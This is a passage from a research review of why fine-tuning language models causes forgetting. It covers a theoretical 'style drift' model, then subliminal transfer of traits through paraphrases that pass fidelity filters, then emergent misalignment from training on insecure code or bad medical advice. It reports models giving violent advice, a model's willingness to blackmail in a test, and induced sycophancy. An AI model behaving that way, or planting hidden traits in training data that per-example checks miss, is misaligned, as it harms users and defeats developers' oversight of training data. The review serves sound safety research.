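with a plus sign if class 1 is right and a minus sign if class 0 is. The teacher's choice of wording makes no difference to this change. Reinforcement learning moves α₁ − α₀ in the same direction, but only P_right times as far. If the classifier also has no style preference (every β is zero) and α₁ − α₀ is a multiple of u, then the population step of either method points along u and strengthens the true rule.

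Theorem 2 concerns style. If every β is zero, reinforcement learning keeps it at zero. A population step of SFT from the same point moves β_a by

η(ρ_a − 1/M)(μ/2 ± u/√(2π))

Here ρ_a is the share of a class's answers in which the teacher uses wording a, and the sign is plus for class 1 and minus for class 0. Liang and colleagues call this movement style drift. The drift is zero if the teacher uses all the wordings equally often, and it has no component along μ if μ is zero.

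Theorem 3 connects style drift to errors. It has four conditions:

- Both methods start from the same weights, which classify the previous task perfectly and have no style preference.
- The new task's mean is not zero.
- The teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other. If class 1 is the class with the stronger preference, its favourite wording has a larger share than the favourite in class 0, by an amount Δ.
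- Each method takes k population steps of size η on the new task, with k at least 1. The training time is τ = kη.

Under these conditions, reinforcement learning makes no errors on either task, whatever the step size and number of steps. SFT makes errors on both tasks whenever τ is above zero and no greater than

τ₀ = ‖μ‖Δ / [4(‖μ‖² + 2)(‖μ‖ + 2)√(2M)]

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the new task's mean. Because the tasks share one rule, the starting classifier is already perfect on the new task too. Correct answers therefore make it worse even at the task they come from.

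### One training step

Let M = 2, and suppose the teacher always replies "yes" to true statements but divides its replies to false ones evenly between "no" and "incorrect". By Theorem 2, a population step changes the style parts as follows:

- "yes": + (η/4)μ + (η / 2√(2π))u
- "correct": − (η/4)μ − (η / 2√(2π))u
- "no" and "incorrect": no change

Suppose each prompt has two coordinates, the first for the evidence that the statement is true and the second for the topic, so u = (1, 0). As in a numerical example by Liang and colleagues, let μ = (0, 3) and let α₁ − α₀ equal u at the start. A step of size 0.1 then moves "yes" by about (0.020, 0.075) and "correct" by the opposite amount, and α₁ − α₀ grows to 1.019 times u.

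Consider the prompt (−0.1, 3), a false statement with weak evidence against it and a typical topic.

| Wording | Weights after the step | Score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | (0.530, 0.075) | 0.172 | 0.238 | 0.293 |
| "correct" | (0.490, −0.075) | −0.274 | 0.238 | 0.188 |
| "no" | (−0.510, 0) | 0.051 | 0.262 | 0.260 |
| "incorrect" | (−0.510, 0) | 0.051 | 0.262 | 0.260 |

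Before the step, "no" and "incorrect" tied for first place, and either was right. After it, the classifier wrongly replies "yes". When the topic is 3, the step also changes the answer from right to wrong for every false statement whose evidence lies between about −0.22 and 0. These statements make up about 8.5 per cent of the new task's prompts, and nearly 6 per cent of the old task's if its mean is (0, 2).

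The teacher answered "yes" only to true statements. But the update adds a multiple of the whole prompt to the weights for "yes", including the topic, which true and false statements share. This makes the classifier more likely to answer "yes" to any statement on that topic. The weights for "correct" change by the opposite amount, so the average for the "true" class stays the same. But the classifier outputs only the single most likely wording, so the decrease for "correct" doesn't offset the increase for "yes". The two ways of saying "false" have a combined probability of 0.519, compared with 0.481 for "true", but they split it evenly, and "yes" is more likely than either.

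This also explains why two of the conditions are needed. If the task mean were zero, prompts with opposite topics would push "yes" in opposite directions along the topic, and these pushes would cancel. If the teacher always said "no" to false statements, the topic would raise "no" as much as "yes", and no prompt's answer would change after this step.

### Choosing by total probability

Suppose the classifier instead added up the probabilities of each class's wordings and chose the class with the larger total. Liang and colleagues don't analyse this rule, but its effect follows from their formulas. If the style scores of "yes" and "correct" are s and −s, the total for class 1 gains an advantage of

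log[(eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2] ≈ s²/2

Under the original rule, the advantage is s. For the prompt above, s is 0.223, which outweighs the semantic term of −0.102 and makes the answer wrong. Under the new rule, the advantage is only 0.025, so the answer stays right.

The style parts sum to zero, so their first-order effects on the total cancel and only a second-order effect remains. Halving the step size halves s but quarters s²/2. In the worked step, choosing by total probability lowers the error rate on the new task from about 8.5 per cent to 1.1 per cent, though style can still cause errors.

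The difference matters for language models because they often sample their replies. When the classifier samples, its chance of answering correctly is the total probability of the right class. For the prompt in the table, that chance fell only from 52.5 to 51.9 per cent. A test that always takes the most likely reply would record a new failure, even though sampling would show almost no change.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had already described this problem in multiple-choice tests. Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, so ranking answers by the probability of a single string favours those with fewer paraphrases. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". The paper proposed dividing each answer's probability by its probability in a generic context.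 For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, another such set, from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines a prediction that chooses among groups of equivalent strings, as in the calculation above. According to the paper, competition can't affect the result when the gap between the two leading options exceeds the total probability of all strings that are not options. In the worked step, the gap between "yes" and "no" is 0.033 and the other two wordings have a combined probability of 0.447, so competition could affect the result.

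### How large the errors become, and how long they last

Liang and colleagues followed a similar pair of tasks through a million steps of size 0.001. The teacher used one wording in 99 per cent of class 1 answers. Errors rose from zero to about 13.4 per cent on the old task and 19.4 per cent on the new one after roughly 800 steps, then fell to 1.25 and 1.81 per cent by the end. Theorem 3 guarantees errors only for the first three of these steps.

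Liang and colleagues prove that errors on both tasks approach zero as population training continues if the step size is at most 2/(1 + ‖μ‖²), so the recovery is not specific to this example. The style drift was still present at the end of their run, but the semantic part had grown large enough to outweigh it at most prompts. In this model, style causes a temporary loss, and a developer who stops training early may get a worse classifier than one who continues.

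The main simulation used eight tasks in sequence, with 25 updates per task, six wordings per class, and teachers with strong, varied preferences. With population updates, reinforcement learning produced no errors at any learning rate, while SFT produced some at every rate from 0.0001 to 0.5. When each update used one sampled prompt, reinforcement learning also produced errors, but fewer than SFT at every rate.

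Lowering the learning rate doesn't change which wording these classifiers score highest, whereas Joshi and colleagues found that it prevents most forgetting. The starting point probably explains the difference. These classifiers began with all their weights at zero, so a lower rate shrinks the semantic and style parts together, and the highest-scoring wording depends only on their relative size. The worked step starts from a classifier that has already learned the rule, and there halving the step size roughly halves the errors.

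Two control experiments support the proposed cause. The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning under population updates vanished when Liang and colleagues set all the task means to zero, and also when they kept the means but had the teachers use every wording equally. In both cases SFT still did worse with sampled prompts, because a finite sample has its own accidental mean and mix of wordings. Drawing prompts from a heavier-tailed distribution instead of a bell curve made little difference to SFT, but reinforcement learning then made errors on up to 1.5 per cent of prompts, since its exact alignment with u depends on the bell curve.

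Reinforcement learning's perfect result also depends on averaging over all possible replies. Real systems sample replies, and rewarding a sampled "yes" raises "yes" above "correct" even though both are right. If the classifier starts with no style preference, these changes average out to zero, but any single one creates a preference. When Liang and colleagues sampled replies, forgetting got closer to the exact version's level as the number of samples per prompt grew. They also reversed some rewards at random. In the sampled runs, reversing the reward for whole classes caused less forgetting than reversing it for individual wordings, as the theory suggests, because only errors in the rewards for individual wordings favour one synonym over another.

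### From the classifier to a language model

The proof shows that style alone can cause errors, but the classifier differs from language models in several ways, so we cannot infer from the proof how much of their forgetting is due to style.

The classifier's prompt vectors never change, whereas fine-tuning a language model also alters the internal representations from which the last layer computes its scores. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, and similarity fell to 0.56 after SFT but only to 0.94 after reinforcement learning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) separates a fast loss of abilities in a model's outputs from a slow drift in its representations, and attributes the drift to noise that accumulates over many updates. The classifier models only the fast loss, so it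 might overstate recovery, since continued training could eventually damage representations that it treats as permanent.

One-token answers are a more serious simplification, because a single token determines both the classifier's wording and its claim. A language model that has learned to open with "The" instead of "4" hasn't given a number yet, so it can still get the sum right. Style drift should therefore cause errors in this way mainly where one token determines both wording and claim, as with "yes" and "no", or the first word of a refusal. Style can cause errors in long answers in other ways, such as when an opening leads the model to skip its working, but the theorems don't cover them.

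Finally, Theorem 3 starts from a classifier with no preference among synonyms, but every real language model has strong preferences. Reinforcement learning pushes up each right wording in proportion to its current probability, so a right wording the model already favours gains more than its synonyms.

### What follows for rewritten data

The same formulas can be applied to a classifier that already has habits. For a wording of the right class, let r_a be its share of the classifier's own probability for that class, and ρ_a its share of the training answers. The average push that SFT gives to its style part on a prompt x is

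η[(ρ_a − 1/M) − P_right(r_a − 1/M)] x

If the classifier is nearly certain of the right class, P_right is close to 1 and the push is close to η(ρ_a − r_a)x. The push then depends on the mismatch between the data's mix of wordings and the classifier's own. A teacher that uses each wording equally often does no harm to a classifier that does the same, but it does harm one that strongly favors some wordings.

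Data rewritten into the classifier's own mix of styles should therefore cause almost no style drift where the classifier is already confident. Where it is less confident, a push of η(1 − P_right)(r_a − 1/M)x remains and strengthens its existing style preferences. *RL's Razor* proves that the reinforcement learning update has the same direction as SFT on the model's own correct answers, so reinforcement learning produces the same effect.

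Rewrites that match the model's mix of phrasings affect training differently from rewrites that always use its most likely phrasing. Suppose a model that is sure of the answer writes "4" nine times in ten and "four" otherwise. If every rewrite uses "4", training pushes "4" up by 0.10 and "four" down by 0.10 each time. If one rewrite in ten uses "four", the pushes cancel on average. The prediction is therefore that a developer should sample rewrites at the model's ordinary level of randomness, preferably several per prompt, instead of taking the most likely one. Rewriting SDFT can only approximate this, because seeing the reference answer shifts the model's mix.

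Theorem 1 also leads to a stronger prediction that rewriting should not reduce what the model learns, because the semantic push doesn't depend on the wording. Results from language models don't clearly support this. De la Fuente and Conmy's student learned the trained trait less strongly from its own rewrites than from GPT-4.1's, though wording may not be the reason.

The image classifier experiment in *RL's Razor* comes closest to a direct test. Labels that followed the model's own mix of right answers caused the least forgetting. For language models, the closest counterpart is TESSY, in which Huang and colleagues had the student model write the connecting phrases. TESSY's gains fit the prediction, but it also shortened the responses, which can't happen in a classifier with one-token answers.

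## What the rewriting model adds and removes

In Liang and colleagues' classifier, synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so rewording an answer can't change its substance, but rewording ordinary sentences can. A model that rewrites an answer chooses every word of the new version, so the rewrite may carry traces of the model. It may also leave out something the original writer meant to say.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

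In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, for example by writing in its system prompt that it loved owls. The teacher then generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. After training on the owl-loving teacher's remaining lists, a student model named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Traits also passed from teacher to student through code and mathematical reasoning, and they included broadly misaligned behaviour as well as favourite animals.

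A list of numbers has almost no meaning to preserve, so the result doesn't show whether a paraphrase can do the same. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one explaining how microscopes magnify objects. The teacher paraphrased each sentence about 15 times under a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal and should "imbue" its answers with that love. The request for each paraphrase conflicted with this prompt by telling the teacher, "You are a lens, not a filter".

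GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded those scoring 0.95 or below. They also discarded paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "fin" for dolphins. The student then trained on 10,000 paraphrases. A control student trained on paraphrases by the same model without a system prompt, so any side effects of paraphrasing, filtering or training should appear in both students.

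In a harder version of the test, the teacher paraphrased sentences attacking its favourite animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how often each model named that animal in 10,000 replies to questions about its favourite animal.

| Animal and sentences | Before training (%) | Neutral teacher (%) | Animal-loving teacher (%) | Difference between teachers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
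| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 |
| Dolphin, hostile | 31.8 | 34.4 | 52.5 | 18.1 |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 |
| Eagle, hostile | 14.0 | 13.5 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Owl, unrelated | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The effect was large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and, for owls, too uncertain to rule out chance. Earlier runs with dogs and flies used a different paraphrasing instruction and showed no effect. The margins of error reflect variation between questions but not between repeated training runs, so the smaller effects are weak evidence.

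The paraphrases may still have differed slightly in meaning. Gisler and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescore samples from the dolphin and eagle runs, and it rejected about 1 to 2 per cent of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. Some of these favoured the animal. For example, a hostile proposal to spend dolphin budgets on something else became a proposal to redirect funds towards dolphins. But the researchers found only seven such cases among the dolphin samples and two among the eagle samples, which seems far too few to explain the results.

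The tone may also have differed slightly. "Enjoy" and "harmony" appeared more often in both the dolphin-loving and the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases of unrelated sentences than in the neutral paraphrases (six to ten uses of each word, against one or none). These counts are tiny, and a long word list will always contain some differences that arise by chance. A warmer tone also wouldn't indicate which animal a student should prefer.

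### How a faithful paraphrase can carry a preference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some point in a sentence the neutral model would write "glides" 10 per cent of the time and the prompted teacher writes it 13 per cent. No single use of "glides" is suspicious, because the neutral model would often have written it too. But training pushes the word up by an average of 0.13 − 0.10, or 0.03, and thousands of such small pushes can add up.

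This explains how a student could learn the teacher's wording. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why a preference for an animal comes with it. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed two such vectors, writing h for the activations of the original model and h′ for those of the trained student:

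v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over prompts x of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The system prompt causes a shift in the teacher, and training causes a shift in the student. In experiments with number lists, the two shifts pointed in similar directions. Apparently, the simplest way for the student to reproduce thousands of small changes in wording is to learn the shift that produced them all, and that shift also changes its answers about animals.

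Blank and colleagues tested this by removing v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data, and the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead undid the student's shift along v_student, more than half of the preference disappeared. They also repeated the paraphrasing experiment with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they prompted to love tigers while it paraphrased the Alpaca dataset. The preference passed to the student, and a single vector again accounted for much of it.

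The account also suggests why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could produce in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were mostly the ones a student could learn from number lists. Neither the vector nor training produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Something similar may explain the gap between dolphins and wolves in GPT-4.1 nano.

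The effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. When they used LoRA, it was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights. It could also disappear when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Blank and colleagues, too, saw no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. These results limit the danger, but many developers use LoRA, as Yang and colleagues did for rewriting SDFT.

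A trait can also be present in the data even if a student fails to pick it up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a method called SALVE to search for the system prompt that would make a set of number lists most probable. SALVE often found a prompt naming the teacher's favorite animal, even when ordinary LoRA training on the same lists barely changed the student. When they trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers, students that had shown almost no effect acquired the preference.

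### What a model adds when it rewrites for itself

In rewriting SDFT, the student is the rewriter, and it is not instructed to adopt a trait. If it gives "glides" a probability of 0.10, it samples the word 10 per cent of the time, and training on those samples on average pushes the probability neither up nor down. Rewriting therefore has no obvious way to introduce a preference that the model lacks. But the prompt is not perfectly neutral and can leave traces, such as the stray opening phrases that students picked up in on-policy SDFT.

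Rewriting may still entrench traits the model already has, especially if the developer always keeps the most probable wording or trains repeatedly on a few samples. It can also remove a correction that the human answers would have supplied. For example, a developer might collect careful human answers partly to reduce a model's overconfidence. If the model rewrites those answers in its usual confident tone, the new data will reinforce that overconfidence.

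Gisler and colleagues' results for control students are weak evidence of entrenchment. The five animals in the table were already among GPT-4.1 nano's favourites, and the model favoured all five slightly more after training on its own neutral paraphrases of unrelated sentences. Only the increases for eagles and elephants were statistically significant, and the preference for eagles didn't increase when the model trained on neutral paraphrases of hostile sentences. Gisler and colleagues suggest that artifacts of the dataset or the training caused the increases, and they didn't design the experiment to test entrenchment.

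The risk is different when the rewriter is an altered copy of the student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary Alpaca instructions. Training the original model on those answers made it better at counting letters, while a control student trained on the unaltered model's answers stayed at its original accuracy of 26.6 per cent. The copy wrote new answers rather than paraphrasing existing ones, so the content could have differed too. But a developer who uses a partly trained version of a model as its rewriter can't assume that only the phrasing will pass to the student.

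### Rewriters from other model families

Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent the same concept. A steering vector taken from Qwen made Qwen's number lists easier to predict, but the corresponding vector in OLMo, a model from another family, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

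A trait can sometimes transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a preference for cats. A student from the same model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, but before training it had not named them once in 1,000 answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, pretraining data and even architectures.

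Traits seem to transfer between model families more easily through natural language than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two earlier studies that suggest this. Gisler and colleagues caution that the text in one of them, which used answers to Alpaca questions, still contained associations with the trait after filtering. Some of that transfer could be ordinary learning from content. No one has tested strictly filtered paraphrases with a teacher and student from different families.

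This gap matters for several methods that use a second model. For example, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a student on a larger Qwen model's rewrites, but the student's science scores couldn't show whether it also took on some of that model's preferences.

A second model can add a trait just by selecting data. Hu and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to choose 25,000 pairs of responses from 740,000 existing ones. They kept the pairs in which a prompt demanding flattery most increased the model's preference for the better-rated response. Student models from several model families became more sycophantic after training on these pairs. A judge that decides which rewrites to keep could introduce its own leanings into the dataset in the same way.

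### A narrower range of writing

Rewriting also removes things. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts. They used most of them to track how writing on Reddit, in local news and in computer science abstracts changed after ChatGPT's release. The variance of a writing complexity score declined in all three. This timing can't show that language models were the cause, so the researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite about 10,000 human-written texts.

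Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. The largest reduction came when Llama rephrased Reddit stories, which cut the variance from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Their detailed results also include a few smaller reductions and one increase, when Llama corrected the grammar of scientific abstracts. The rewrites seemed to keep the core content. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of each text and its rewrite, which RAFT uses as a filter, was above 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases.

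Rewriting weakened clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from the original texts. On the rewritten texts, the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by about 6 points on average. For age it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 of random guessing. The classifiers also more often mistook the writers for older people, men and Democrats, so rewriting replaced some of the writers' habits with others.

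This narrowing is partly the aim of self-rewriting, because the developer wants answers by many people to sound like one model. Much of what disappeared was style in the sense used here. But some clues about a writer come from what they choose to mention. In the original texts, people who valued loyalty used more words about friends, and this link vanished after rewriting. If it vanished because the models removed mentions of friends, they changed the content as well.

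*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about meaning. Three models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, using comments by a human expert. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits.

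Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models moved the essays' embeddings much farther than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. They interpret this as a change in meaning, whereas Sourati and colleagues interpret high similarity between embeddings as evidence that meaning survived. Embeddings reflect vocabulary and tone as well as claims, so neither result is conclusive about meaning. The reversed argument is better evidence that meaning changed, although a few examples can't show how often this happens.

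### A hedge, a reason and an emphasis

Suppose someone asks whether to repot an orchid while it is flowering. A person answers:

"Probably not, because disturbing the roots can make it drop its flowers. But I'd check the roots first, and if they're brown and soft, I'd repot now because rot is the bigger danger."

A model, with this answer in view, writes:

You should wait until an orchid's blooms fade before repotting it, unless the roots are rotting.

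Both answers are invented. They give nearly the same advice, and the second is clear and fluent, but three things have changed.

The rewriting model changed the opening from "Probably not" to "No". One way to tell whether a change is only stylistic is to ask whether one version could be true while the other is false. Here, "Probably not" could be true while "No" is false, because "probably" allows for the possibility that a healthy orchid would tolerate the move. The hedge is therefore substance. In "you'll probably want to save your work first", the same word is mostly politeness, and removing it would change little.

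The rewrite also omits the reason, which is by definition a loss of substance, even though the conclusion remains. A student trained on the original could learn that disturbed roots endanger flowers and apply this to other plants, while a student trained on the rewrite would learn only a rule about orchids.

The change in emphasis is the hardest to classify as style or substance. Both versions mention rot, but the person puts checking the roots first, while the model treats rot as an exception at the end. If the rewrite had only moved the claim that rot is the bigger danger, the change would be close to style. But it dropped that claim, which was where the person disagreed with the usual guides.

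Models often drop hedges when they paraphrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases of scientific findings changed the degree of certainty, and most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. In one radiology report, chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

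On the scientific sentences, instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases only from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent. They also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. Always taking the most probable next token made the problem worse, mainly by raising certainty. This result and the classifier results both suggest sampling rewrites at the model's ordinary level of randomness.

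Repeated rewriting can add to the damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40 per cent after five rounds of paraphrasing its own previous version. A pipeline that rewrites an answer several times should therefore compare the last version with the original, not with the version before it.

### What each check would miss

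The three main ways to check whether a rewrite kept the meaning are to compare final answers, measure the similarity of embeddings, or use a judge model. The table gives the likely result of each check for the orchid answer, a reversed conclusion, and a trait like those in the animal experiments.

| Change in the rewrite | Caught by final answer? | Caught by similarity? | Caught by judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
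| "Probably" becomes "No" | No | Unlikely | If asked about certainty |
| The reason disappears | No | Perhaps, in a short answer | If asked about omissions |
| Rot becomes an exception | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| "Don't repot" becomes "repot" | Yes | Perhaps not | Usually |
| A faint trait across many rewrites | No | No | No |

Matching final answers ignores the reasoning, and for advice, the developer would first have to decide what counts as the final answer. A similarity score works for any text but has the weaknesses of RAFT's filter. It could accept a rewrite that dropped "probably" and reject the style changes the developer wanted.

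A judge model can look for particular kinds of change, but its answer depends heavily on the question. If asked whether two orchid answers agree, it could reasonably say yes even if one hedges more than the other. To detect changes in hedging, Belem and colleagues had to ask specifically which text expressed its main finding with more certainty. Their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual annotator did. But the annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so even people lack a firm standard for this.

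Gisler and colleagues used two judges, and the second accepted between 35 and 52 per cent of the paraphrases of hostile sentences that the first had rejected. The first judge accepted about 84 per cent of the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases of unrelated sentences but only 39 per cent of its paraphrases of hostile ones. Discarding rejected rewrites may therefore leave fewer examples of opinions that differ from the model's, as well as fewer hard problems.

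A more careful judge would list the original's claims, reasons and hedges, then look for each one in the rewrite. Belem and colleagues do something similar for whole documents by matching each claim to its counterpart before comparing certainty, though they have not yet validated this method against human judgements. With such a list, the judge would notice the missing reason in the orchid answer, but would notice the lost emphasis only if the list included the comparison between rot and falling flowers.

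None of these checks can find a trait that exists only as a slight bias across thousands of faithful rewrites, because each check looks at one rewrite at a time. A developer would have to test the whole dataset, for example by training one student on the rewrites and another on rewrites by an unaltered model, then comparing their behaviour. Another option is SALVE, which recovered 20 prompts from number lists written by teachers that favoured one of four animals, and 18 of those prompts named the right animal. But SALVE probably couldn't detect entrenchment, because the prompt that best explains a model's neutral rewrites is the neutral prompt.

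## Rewording harmful training answers: does the damage follow the content?

Most of the training answers discussed so far were correct or at least harmless, so unfamiliar wording was a plausible cause of the damage. When the answers are harmful, their content is the obvious possible cause. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If the content causes this effect, a faithful rewording should preserve it, and self-rewriting would not prevent it.

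In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and no warning. The model then gave misaligned replies, such as violent advice, to 20 per cent of a small set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its messages.

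Later work has qualified both the contrast and the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after training on the requested insecure code, but only when the test questions resemble the training prompts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs.

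### Deleting, correcting and paraphrasing the same answers

Bad medical advice can produce the effect in much smaller models. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, mixed 6,849 bad medical answers with an equal number of harmless chat examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the mixture. In other runs, Epifano deleted a random share of the bad answers, replaced them with correct answers to the same questions, or paraphrased them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the corrections and the paraphrases, with instructions to preserve every claim in the paraphrases, including the false ones.

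Each trained model answered 56 open questions 20 times each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers (those above 50 for coherence) that scored below 30 for alignment. The rate was 28.5 per cent with all the bad advice left in. The table gives the rates after each change, averaged over three training runs.

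| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Paraphrased | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | – | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | – | 14.1 |

Correcting half of the bad answers halved the rate, but deleting half barely changed it. This is partly because every run had the same number of training steps, so the model saw the remaining answers more often after a deletion. Deleting half of the bad answers reduced how often the model saw bad answers by only about a third. The advantage of correction over deletion is clear at 25 and 50 per cent but could be chance at 10 per cent. The advantage also appeared with a Gemma model and with bad financial advice.

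Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar pattern for two unwanted traits in a Gemini model, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the training answers to 5 to 10 per cent of the prompts with another model's answers removed the traits, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The replacements differed from the originals in both content and style, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

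After training on Epifano's harmful answers, the model still scored within a point of the original on multiple-choice medical exam questions. But a judge's rating of its written answers to 200 new medical questions fell from 93 out of 100 to below 41. The training seems to have changed how the model answers rather than what it knows, so this damage is different from forgetting.

### What the paraphrases can show

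A correction changes both the wording of an answer and its claims. The paraphrases control for the wording, because the same rewriter reworded the answers but kept their claims. With the paraphrases, the misalignment rate rose by 1.2 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 3.3, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. GPT-4o's correct answers, which came with the original dataset, worked about as well as Gemini's corrections (25.1 against 24.8). The benefit of correction therefore seems to come from what the new answers claim.

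The paraphrases are much weaker evidence about where the harm comes from. They replaced only 685 of the 6,849 bad answers, and deleting the same 685 left the rate at 28.4. Even paraphrases that made those answers harmless might therefore have left the rate about the same. Epifano did not paraphrase a larger share, so the experiment can't distinguish paraphrases that are as harmful as the originals from harmless ones.

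It also doesn't test self-rewriting, because neither the bad advice nor the paraphrases were in Qwen's own words. Language models wrote both, so there may have been little unfamiliar style to remove. A judge scored the paraphrases about as bad as the originals (82.9 against 81.6 out of 100), but nobody checked each claim. Epifano found that the meaning had drifted in places. In one paraphrase, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe", the same loss of hedging that Belem and colleagues found in scientific sentences. This drift makes bad advice worse, which could hide a small benefit from the new wording.

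A better test would be to have Qwen restate all 6,849 answers in its own words, and to check each claim. If the misalignment rate stayed near 28 per cent, wording could explain little of the harm.

Another of Epifano's comparisons suggests that the form of the harmless data matters. After deleting a quarter of the bad advice, Epifano added 1,712 answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. With answers written by people, the misalignment rate was 26.3 per cent, about the same as with deletion alone, so helpful content was not enough to counteract the bad advice. With Gemini's rewrites, the rate was 21.8 per cent, although one of the three judge models did not find a clear difference. Telling Gemini to be especially careful and honest did not measurably lower the rate further. The rewrites may have worked better because their form was closer to the model's own, or because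 they were better answers.

### Quick repair

Epifano also tried to repair models that had already trained on all the bad advice. After 107 more training steps on corrected medical answers, the misalignment rate fell from 28.5 to 2.4 per cent. Correct answers to other medical questions worked just as well. The same number of steps on ordinary chat, with answers of similar length, lowered the rate to 14.9 per cent.

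About half of the misalignment therefore went away after training on chat unrelated to medicine, even though harmful content had probably caused it. So a quick recovery, such as the LessWrong students' recovery in mathematics, is weak evidence that style caused the damage.

Response length can also make recovery look quicker than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect was an artefact of response length. When the lengths matched and the content stayed the same, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

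### Wrong answers written by people

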